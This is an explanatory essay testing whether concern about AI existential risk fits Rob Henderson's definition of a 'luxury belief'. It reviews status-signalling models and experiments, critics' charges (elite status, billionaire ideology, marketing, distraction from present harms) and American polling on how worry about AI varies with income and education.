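# Is concern about AI doom a "luxury belief" of affluent elites?

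## What a luxury belief is and how to test for one

AI doom, also called existential risk from AI, is the prospect that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, campaigners and funders who work to prevent it. Many of the movement's critics dispute the risk. Some, including the investor Marc Andreessen, also say the fear is a "luxury belief", an opinion affluent people hold because it makes them look good, while the policies that follow from it would harm others. The phrase predates its use against AI doom, and its definition is precise enough to test whether a belief fits it.

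### From luxury goods to luxury beliefs

The American writer Rob Henderson coined the term "luxury belief" in 2019. He defines luxury beliefs as those that "confer status on the rich at very little cost" and harm the lower class. Henderson grew up in foster homes, joined the military and then went to Yale, where richer students' opinions struck him as signs of class. His essay *Luxury Beliefs* (2019), in the magazine Quillette, starts from the economist Thorstein Veblen's late-nineteenth-century argument that rich people buy wasteful things to prove they can afford them. Henderson's modern example is the $900 winter coat popular at Yale and Harvard, which cost about what a typical American earned in a week. But he argued that luxury goods have become more affordable and showing them off wins less admiration, so the affluent now display their status through opinions instead.

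Defunding the police, which means cutting police budgets and usually spending the money on social services, became one of Henderson's standard examples. He wrote in *Luxury Beliefs are Like Possessions* that a person can gain standing among friends by shouting the slogan, without ever answering for what happens to policing. If crime then rises, only the rich can afford private guards. Henderson added that the wealthiest Americans were by far the most supportive of defunding in 2020 and 2021, a claim that an essay in The Free Press traces to a national YouGov survey. Goldberg (2022) looked only at Democrats in *Is Defunding the Police a "Luxury Belief"?* About 35% of them backed lower police spending in a large 2020 survey, and support was higher among white and Asian Democrats than among black and Hispanic ones. That fits Henderson's argument loosely, since race is a poor stand-in for class.

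Most of Henderson's targets are on the left, though the definition doesn't require this. In *Luxury Beliefs are Real*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk defends a revised version of the concept. He applies it to affluent conservatives who oppose state help with medical care partly because they have never had to skip a doctor's visit for lack of money.

### Four tests

Henderson's definition packs several claims into one sentence, and anyone who calls an opinion a luxury belief is committed to all of them. Taken apart, they give four questions:

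1. Who holds the belief? It should be more common among affluent or highly educated people than among everyone else.
2. Does it bring status? People who voice it should rise in the eyes of those whose opinion they care about.
3. Do its holders escape its costs? If the world acted on the belief, money or connections should shield them.
4. Do poorer people pay those costs?

A luxury belief requires more than hypocrisy. One contributor to *yet another critique of luxury beliefs*, on the forum LessWrong, considered a Republican who approves of churchgoing but stays at home. He holds a luxury belief only if church harms the people who attend and he avoids that harm by staying away. Popularity among the rich is not enough either, because rich people also hold many opinions that don't impress anyone.

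In a later version of the 2019 essay, *Thorstein Veblen's Theory of the Leisure Class*, Henderson argued that luxury beliefs trickle down like fashions in clothing, as the classes below copy the elite and the elite moves on to something new. On that account, a belief that is common among poor people today may still have begun as an elite one, which makes the idea harder to refute. A critic who relies on this argument should be able to show that the opinion appeared first at the top and spread downwards later.

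The four questions don't test whether a belief is true. A well-paid doctor might say that smoking causes cancer and want a heavy tax on cigarettes. Her colleagues approve, she does not smoke, and the tax falls hardest on poorer smokers. Her opinion about the tax therefore passes every test for a luxury belief, even though she is right that smoking causes cancer. A belief in lucky lottery numbers fails the tests, because it earns no one prestige and the people who act on it lose their own money, but it is also false. Likewise, the danger from AI does not depend on whether the people who fear it are rich or seeking status.

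### A model of status signalling

Status signalling means saying or doing something because it leads others to rank you higher. In *Luxury beliefs* (2024), Margaret Samahita, an economist at University College Dublin, models Henderson's idea as a status-signalling game with two players, a speaker and an observer.

The speaker is either high-status or low-status, and the observer cannot see which. The speaker voices either a mainstream opinion, which carries no burden, or a luxury belief, which does. The burden may be the material effect of living by the belief, or the discomfort of professing it while knowing what it would do. In either case, Samahita assumes the burden is lighter for high-status people, who can more easily live as the belief prescribes.

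The observer hears the opinion, estimates how likely the speaker is to be high-status, and grants esteem in proportion to that estimate. If *p* is the estimate after hearing the luxury belief, *q* is the estimate after hearing the mainstream one, and *b* is what the observer gains from dealing with a high-status person, then the speaker's status gain from choosing the luxury belief is *b* × (*p* − *q*). Speakers state the luxury belief if this gain is at least as large as what they lose by doing so.

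Suppose the cost is 2 for a high-status speaker and 8 for a low-status one. What happens depends on the size of the gain:

| Status gain | High-status speaker's net result | Low-status speaker's net result | Who states the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | Neither |
| 5 | +3 | −3 | High-status only |
| 10 | +8 | +2 | Both |

At a gain of 5, the belief works as Henderson described. Only high-status people voice it, so anyone who hears it can infer the speaker's rank. At a gain of 10, low-status people also benefit from voicing it, and the belief no longer separates the two groups. If a fifth of the population is high-status, an observer who hears the belief gives the speaker a one-in-five chance of being high-status, the same as before anyone spoke. This resembles the trickle-down Henderson describes, although Samahita's game has only one round and no new belief for the elite to adopt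 next.

The game's payoffs leave out the speaker's sincere opinion, so the game describes what people would say if status were their only motive. It produces Henderson's pattern only if the belief suggests high status and has smaller downsides for people at the top. Samahita tested the first condition by experiment, and the economist Bryan Caplan had already attacked the second.

### Does a political opinion cost anyone anything?

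Caplan, in *What's Really Wrong with "Luxury Beliefs"*, agrees with Henderson that elites suffer almost nothing for their mistaken political views, but argues that the same is true of everyone else. A person's expected loss from supporting a bad policy is the harm it would do to them multiplied by the chance that their support brings it about. For one voter, that chance is close to zero. Suppose defunding the police would cost a poor person $5,000 and a rich person $500, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome. The poor person's expected loss is a twentieth of a cent and the rich person's is a two-hundredth of a cent. Caplan finds it bizarre to call such beliefs a luxury when everyone can afford them.

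This objection is a serious problem in Samahita's game. If both costs are zero, any status gain, however small, leads everybody to state the belief, so stating it no longer signals anyone's rank. Henderson partly concedes the point in the later version of his essay, where he grants that anyone can adopt a belief and that beliefs are cheaper than goods. He responds with the analogy that someone with $50 can burn $10, while someone with $5 cannot. But the analogy assumes that voicing an opinion uses something up, which Caplan denies. The blogger Noah Smith, in *Are "luxury beliefs" a real thing?*, suggests that it might use up time and effort. He notes that believing in Marxism-Leninism is free, but spending hours a day defending Stalin online is not.

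Caplan allows that lifestyle beliefs are different. A student with rich parents can survive wrongly thinking drugs are low-risk more easily than a poor teenager can. But if such beliefs behaved like luxury goods, the rich would indulge in them and the poor would prudently abstain. Caplan observes that drug abuse and family breakdown are instead more common among the poor.

The best reply to Caplan, from a reader's comment under his essay, is that elites run most institutions, so they have more influence than one vote each and their errors do more damage. In support, the Free Press essay cites a 2014 study in which strong support among the top tenth of American earners doubled a policy's chance of adoption, while strong support among the middle class made almost no difference.

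The reply supports part of Henderson's claim by explaining how collective elite opinion could hurt poorer people. It does not show that a poor individual loses more by voicing the opinion, since a single member of the top tenth is still one among millions. The two questions therefore make more sense when asked about groups and policies than about individual speakers. If the policy were adopted, would affluent people be shielded from its effects, and would poorer people bear them? For AI doom, that means asking who would bear the losses from slowing AI.

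### Two experiments

Samahita ran two online experiments in spring 2024, both with Americans recruited in roughly equal numbers from Democrats, Republicans and independents. The figures here come from the October 2024 draft. Samahita published the paper in 2026 in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, and the published figures may differ, especially on education, where the draft's result depends heavily on the choice of analysis.

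In Study 1, 299 people rated their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Samahita took the statements from articles that had called such views luxury beliefs. Their topics included defunding the police, open borders, white privilege and drug laws. One statement was about degrowth, the view that societies should put social and ecological well-being ahead of economic growth. Of the twelve, it is probably the most similar to a call to slow AI, because both involve giving up some growth for something else.

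Richer people agreed less. With other characteristics held constant, those earning $125,000 or more scored 0.43 points lower than those earning under $25,000. More educated people agreed slightly more, by about 0.11 points for each step on a six-step education scale, but this difference shrank by half or more and lost statistical significance once Samahita accounted for age, sex, race and political views. Among Democrats alone, the education difference remained significant, and those with lower incomes also agreed more. The typical believer in this sample was a well-educated Democrat without much money, unlike Henderson's baby millionaires. Samahita had not planned the party breakdown in advance and treats it as exploratory.

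The same people also guessed the education and income of someone who agreed with each statement, with a $2 bonus for a correct guess. Hearing that a person held a luxury belief, rather than its reverse, made them about 18 percentage points more likely to guess that the person was currently at college and about 18 points more likely to choose the lowest income bracket, under $50,000. They pictured a student, and Republicans pictured someone of especially low standing. The luxury belief idea assumes that these opinions suggest high status, but they did not in this sample.

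Henderson's own example, defunding the police, did no better. Its supporters were not noticeably better educated, and other people guessed that they were less educated. Goldberg had earlier found that support for defunding rose with socioeconomic status, though Samahita notes that ideology predicted support better than income or education did. The two results could both be right, because Goldberg's data came from the months after the killing of George Floyd and Samahita's from 2024, and the belief may have become less fashionable in those four years.

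Study 2 tested whether people voice these beliefs to impress others. Samahita paired up 534 people and told one member of each pair that their partner would see their answers, while the other member's answers stayed private. If people were signalling, those with an audience should have agreed more, but they agreed 0.03 points less. The margin of error makes a positive effect much above a tenth of a point unlikely. An audience also made no more difference to people who cared what others thought of them, or to those who believed that most participants shared the view.

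How much this counts against Henderson depends on where he thinks the signalling happens. Samahita points out that the setting was close to anonymous and that participants mostly did not expect strong agreement from their audience, both of which weaken any motive to show off. Strangers on a survey platform are a poor substitute for peers at Yale. Only 13% of the people in Study 1, about forty, earned $125,000 or more. The experiments are fairly good evidence that these opinions do not work as status symbols among Americans at large, but weak evidence about elite circles, where Henderson first noticed them.

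Neither experiment included questions about AI, so judging whether concern about AI doom is a luxury belief requires other evidence, beginning with who makes the charge and what they say about the people they accuse.

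## Who calls AI doom an elite belief, and why

Critics who call AI doom an elite belief may mean one of three things. Some think people voice the fear because it makes them look important. Some trace it to an ideology that billionaires pay for. Others suspect AI companies of encouraging it because the fear of a product that could end the world makes that product sound powerful. Writers often combine these charges, but the targets differ, and only the charge about status closely matches Henderson's definition of a luxury belief.

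| Charge | Main targets | Tests it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Doom brings status | Experts, public intellectuals and their educated audiences | All four |
| Doom is a billionaire ideology | Rich futurists and the movements they fund | Who holds the belief, and whether poorer people pay (if doom draws attention away from present harms) |
| Doom sells AI | AI companies and their staff | Whether holders escape the costs, since they would profit |

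### Doom as a status symbol

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. One is a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He gives it a dozen names, with "existential risk" listed first, followed by sustainability, tech ethics, de-growth and others. A separate entry attacks the "ivory tower", whose credentialed experts he accuses of indulging in "luxury beliefs" and playing God with other people's lives, "with total insulation from the consequences".

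These are two separate entries, and Andreessen never directly applies the phrase "luxury belief" to AI doom in the manifesto. Readers can easily make the connection themselves, because another entry calls the wish for deceleration and de-growth "so trendy among our elites". Elsewhere he writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Together, these passages cover most of Henderson's definition, though Andreessen doesn't say that the dead would mostly be poor.

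Andreessen offers no evidence about who believes in AI doom. The manifesto has a list of "patron saints" instead of endnotes, starting with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two accounts that promote effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters, the accelerationists, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Andreessen also writes that people captured by anti-technology ideas hold values "damaging to both themselves and the people they care about". This fits poorly with the idea of a luxury belief, which is supposed to leave the people who hold it unharmed. A commentator in Fortune (2023) thought the manifesto's ivory tower entry should amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley, presumably because "unelected" and "unaccountable" also describe rich technology investors.

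The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) comes closer to a theory of how warning about AI doom earns status. The columnist had watched *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive who tours the world warning about superintelligent AI, and dismisses such warnings as "yet another elite boondoggle". The columnist argues that a tech founder, computer scientist or failed politician can become a public intellectual by talking about existential risk, and that the educated elite supplies the audience because it enjoys predictions that the world will end and likes to blame capitalists. The column adds that the proposed remedies would create more jobs for the same elite in committees, institutes and think tanks.

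The part about jobs describes ordinary self-interest. In Samahita's model, a luxury belief signals rank only if voicing it requires a sacrifice, and a belief that brings its holders salaries doesn't meet that condition. The part about public intellectuals is a claim about status, but the column supports it mainly by arguing that prophets of AI doom appeared just as the market for climate alarm collapsed. They were around much earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about how AI might kill everyone, in 2014. The theory also doesn't fit everyone the columnist names. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, had little need of a documentary to make him respectable.

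Critics seem to rarely call AI doom a "luxury belief" directly. Most who have a similar idea use other words or criticize something broader. The Substack essay *Why smart people make weak arguments* raises the possibility that "aesthetic opposition to AI is classist", comparable to opposing the industrial revolution because cheap factory goods threatened luxury crafts. But this argument depends on AI mainly benefiting less well-off people, and it concerns distaste for AI in general. In 2023 The Washington Post ran a piece on how elite schools like Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to dismissals of AI risk, the newspaper quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. The piece's charge of elitism is about who holds the belief. If the belief is fashionable at Stanford, it could be a status symbol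 there, but showing this would take evidence that students gain standing by voicing it.

### Doom as a billionaire ideology

The charge from the left is older. In a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, wrote that hand-wringing about superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism already present in algorithms. She said the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced discrimination had nearer threats. On this view, concern about AI doom is a luxury in the everyday sense, a worry for people who have few others. Crawford's argument doesn't require anyone to gain status from holding the belief.

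Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres later supported the charge with a historical account. Their term "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Between them, members of these movements hope to enhance human beings, build superhuman machines, settle space, reason better, use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and protect the far future.

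*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper. They trace all seven movements to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and they see the eugenicists' obsession with IQ in the movements today. Members also share a story in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will bring paradise if it has the right values and doom if it doesn't. Either way, AGI becomes the most important project in the world. Billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz have backed the movements. Gebru and Torres argue that the companies racing to build AGI can call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products and gather power.

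Andreessen is on Gebru and Torres's list of rich backers too. They group people who fear AGI with people who long for it, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. If so, both camps have rich patrons, and having them is no reason to side with Andreessen against the people he attacks. The list shows that some very rich people take AI doom seriously, but not how many people without money do.

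Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, comparing the seven movements to liberal democracy, a set of assumptions that Republicans and Democrats share without noticing. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all, though an effective altruist may well worry about AI without having any interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is a factual one about whether AI will threaten human survival within 30 years. People who expect it to will worry about AI, while others will worry more about climate change.

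Torres partly agrees. In the Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres separates two meanings of "existential risk". The movements use it as a technical term for anything that would stop humanity from reaching its long-term potential, which may include filling the universe with digital people. Torres rejects that ideal as the vision of "privileged white men at elite universities and within Silicon Valley". In the ordinary sense, the phrase means that everyone dies, and Torres says that of course people should care about that.

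Torres doubts the ordinary kind of risk, arguing that nobody has given a plausible account of how AGI would kill everyone, that appeals to a superintelligence's unimaginable powers could support any conclusion, and that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss would justify absurd precautions, such as never sneezing in case it destroys the universe. Whether these arguments are right doesn't depend on anyone's background or on who invented the idea of AI doom. Similarly, Francis Galton, with whom Gebru and Torres begin their history of eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which statisticians use without endorsing eugenics.

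The origins of a belief matter more to someone who can't judge the arguments and has to rely on who believes them. Ten people who all got the idea from the same online forum provide closer to one independent opinion than ten. But Torres also finds it "unfortunate" that the computer scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now share the worry, and doesn't trace their views to the seven movements. People who reach the same worry from outside those movements add some independent support.

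AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more limited complaint. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the arithmetic longtermists use to rank them. Longtermists multiply the chance of extinction by almost endless future generations, so even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights.

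That is a fair objection to some longtermist arguments, but concern about AI doom doesn't have to depend on them. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp's other objection is harder to answer. The 1% comes from asking experts for their personal judgement about something that has never happened, rather than from observed frequencies like those of coin flips.

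### Doom as a sales pitch

By 2026, people who agreed on little else suspected that talk of AI doom was advertising. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), called worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Messer (2026), who expects AI to bring a magical age, wrote of AI doom in *The death of humanity*, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something."

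Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction helps companies sell AI. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and companies need a technology of extraordinary power to justify that money. In his account, nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction, and a technology that could wipe out civilization also seems capable of routine tasks like answering work emails.

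Serazio's essay appeared after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that the risk can be real and the warning can still help sell the product, "intentional or not".

Those last words make the charge easier to defend but much less damaging, because Serazio no longer has to show that anyone is insincere, only that warnings make AI more attractive to buyers or investors. His evidence for this is thin. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and he also mentions advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Warnings of doom may be aimed at investors instead of customers, but Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular,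 and it isn't obvious why telling people that it may kill them would make them like it more.

The charge also fits some people better than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has AI to sell. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, which would leave AI companies with much less to sell. Senator Bernie Sanders has no AI product either, and he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast criticising AI hype. They may be right that he is mistaken about the threat, but a commercial motive can't explain his concern.

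Müller and Spielkamp argue that concern about doom might suit AI companies. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it escapes control and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Companies can therefore fund research on extinction without risking their current business, whereas stricter rules on present harms could threaten it. This argument works for a company that only funds research, but it fails once people who fear doom demand limits on AI development itself. Signatories of a widely publicised open letter did so in March 2023, when they called for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems.

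Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have sped it up. If he is right, that gives some support to Serazio's point about effects without assuming bad faith. It also creates a problem for anyone who makes both the sales charge and the luxury belief charge. Andreessen complains that fear of AI will hold the technology back and lead to deaths. If the fear mainly helps companies raise money and build faster, the harm he describes doesn't occur, though faster development may cause other harms.

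One version of the sales charge does involve status. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. An executive who persuades the public of this gains a good deal of prestige. But that prestige comes from claiming to be the protector, so someone who merely fears AI doom doesn't gain it.

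### Does doom distract from present harms?

Critics still make Crawford's complaint that AI doom is a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Torres makes the complaint on behalf of marginalised communities, and even the Spectator columnist ends by calling films like *Chasing Utopia* an unhelpful distraction from threats to civil rights. If they are right, concern about AI doom could hurt poorer people even without slowing AI, because harms that fall on them would get less attention.

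Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in Study 2. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

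The doom headlines did make people more worried about doom. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If doom distracts, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi report, with a dash where they give no result:

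| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 came very close to significance, so Study 2 gave the claim some support. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

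The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited the paper as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously reported no consistent evidence that stories about doom make people care less about present harms. Their result is fairly convincing for ordinary readers' opinions just after seeing a few headlines, but months of coverage might have a different effect. Attention is also scarcer in a newsroom or a senator's office than in a survey, where people can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. Müller and Spielkamp object largely to foundation grants and the advisers those grants place with legislators, and an experiment on newspaper headlines can't show whether that money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

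## Whether people outside the elite share the worry

If AI doom is a luxury belief, concern about it should rise with income and education. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about extinction in 2026, but they usually broke the answers down by party instead of class. Much of the evidence on class therefore comes from broader questions about AI.

### General unease and fear of extinction

Most AI polls measure vaguer concerns than fear of doom. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast. People could give either answer because they fear for their jobs, without having thought about extinction.

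Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

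In September 2026, Quinnipiac University phoned random numbers and asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Other polls from 2026 give lower figures. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In 2023 the two groups were about level, at 42% and 45%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports on an online poll about the risk of AI destroying humanity, which the polling firm Public First ran for Politico, also in September. In a Chinese-language report on the poll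 by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, 17% thought destruction almost certain and 46% thought the risk large or moderate, which adds up to the same 63%.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the lowest figure, with 27% of respondents thinking AI was likely to cause human extinction. The poll surveyed 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in May and June.

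Who pays for a poll matters because the sponsor usually has a say in the questions. Quinnipiac's poll is a university project, and the Pew Charitable Trusts fund Pew. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC pay for their joint polls, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), by contrast, campaigns for stricter rules. In AIPI's June online poll of 1,007 likely voters, *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Respondents had to give one answer to both statements, and the second is hard to oppose.

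### How polls can overstate belief in doom

Roser is right that the 73% means most Americans believe there is a risk. The figure doesn't show that most expect doom, because someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" do so. Some of the 73% may also not have runaway AI in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

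Pollsters also raise a subject that respondents might never have brought up. Eileen Yam, a research director at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. On some AI questions, about a fifth of Pew's respondents choose "not sure" when they can. A pollster who doesn't offer that option will count some of those people as worried or optimistic.

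AI's salience, meaning how much it matters to people when nobody prompts them, is much lower than concern about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. This leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of other voters. If these rounded figures are close, expecting AI to end humanity makes almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

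Concern about AI also looks weaker when people compare it with other dangers. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, fewer picked AI than nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) or a pandemic (26%).

These problems make 73% a poor estimate of how many people share the AI safety movement's view of the danger. But they don't much support the luxury belief charge, because all of them could inflate concern among rich and poor people alike.

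### Does worry rise with income and education?

Breaking a poll's answers down by group can show whether worry rises with class. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and asked whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development. Among white voters, 46% of those with a college degree were optimistic, compared with 41% of those without one.

The gap of 5 points could be a product of chance. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

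1.96 × √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂* )

If each group had 2,000 people, the margin of error on the 5-point gap would be about 3.1 points (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/2,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/2,000)), so the true gap probably lies between 2 and 8 points.

Weighting widens this range. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the estimate less precise than one from the same number of equally weighted people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) puts the resulting "design effect" at 1.68 for its own survey. If Blue Rose's survey had the same design effect, the margin would grow by the square root of 1.68, to about 4 points, and the gap would only just be distinguishable from zero. Smaller polls can't detect such a gap. A May poll by CBS News (2026) included 497 white graduates and 808 white non-graduates, which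 would give a margin of about 5.5 points even before allowing for weighting.

The gap is also the opposite of what the luxury belief charge implies, since graduates were more optimistic than non-graduates. Nearly the same share of each group was pessimistic (44% of graduates and 43% of non-graduates), but non-graduates were more often undecided.

The pattern is clearer for income, and it is again the opposite of what the luxury-belief claim predicts. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people with lower incomes tended to view AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to view it as a benefit. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 54% of voters in households with $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while 60% of women without degrees viewed it unfavourably. These questions were about AI in general rather than doom, and poorer people may simply be more afraid for their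 jobs.

Broader research finds little connection between class and attitudes to AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) notes that earlier surveys found no consistent link between these attitudes and either education or income. In an American study from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in how much people worried about AI. Only being spiritual and being a woman noticeably predicted worry, and both effects were small.

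Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide some support for each side. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI rose with education and income, as we would expect if concern about AI were a luxury belief. But when respondents chose between pairs of imaginary rules, some aimed at safety and others at innovation, those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. The rules concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the result provides little direct evidence about fear of extinction. Still, if wanting to slow AI were a luxury belief, elites should be more willing than other people to give up innovation for safety.

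One comparison does concern extinction. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters for AIPI whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates the same question, and about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both figures. By the formula above, the gap is 30 points, give or take 6.5. The surveys took place at different times and the students were much younger than the average voter, so class may explain only part of the difference. But if fear of AI doom were mainly an elite belief, we would expect more agreement at Harvard than among voters.

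Experience in the technology industry doesn't seem to matter much either. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in tech said they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

Unease about AI tends to be higher in richer countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, explains that people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety in Britain, Germany and the United States, a modest one in India, and none in China that they could distinguish from chance. These surveys weren't about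 extinction, and a difference between countries doesn't show that richer people within a country worry more, though a critic could still cite them to call worry about AI a luxury of rich countries.

### The strong version of the belief

The accusers' best reply is that these polls measure the wrong belief. Almost anyone will admit to some concern, but the accusers associate the Bay Area with the much stronger opinion that doom is likely and that governments should therefore halt the development of more powerful AI.

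Polls do measure both halves of this, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 27% in The Argument's poll called extinction likely, and the 17% in Politico's thought it almost certain. Support for a halt varies even more, depending on what else people can choose:

| Poll | Alternative to a halt | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | Mandatory safety measures for advanced AI | 21% |
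| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026, as reported by Sputnik | Continuing, because AI can bring benefits | 48% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | No regulation of AI developers | 63% |

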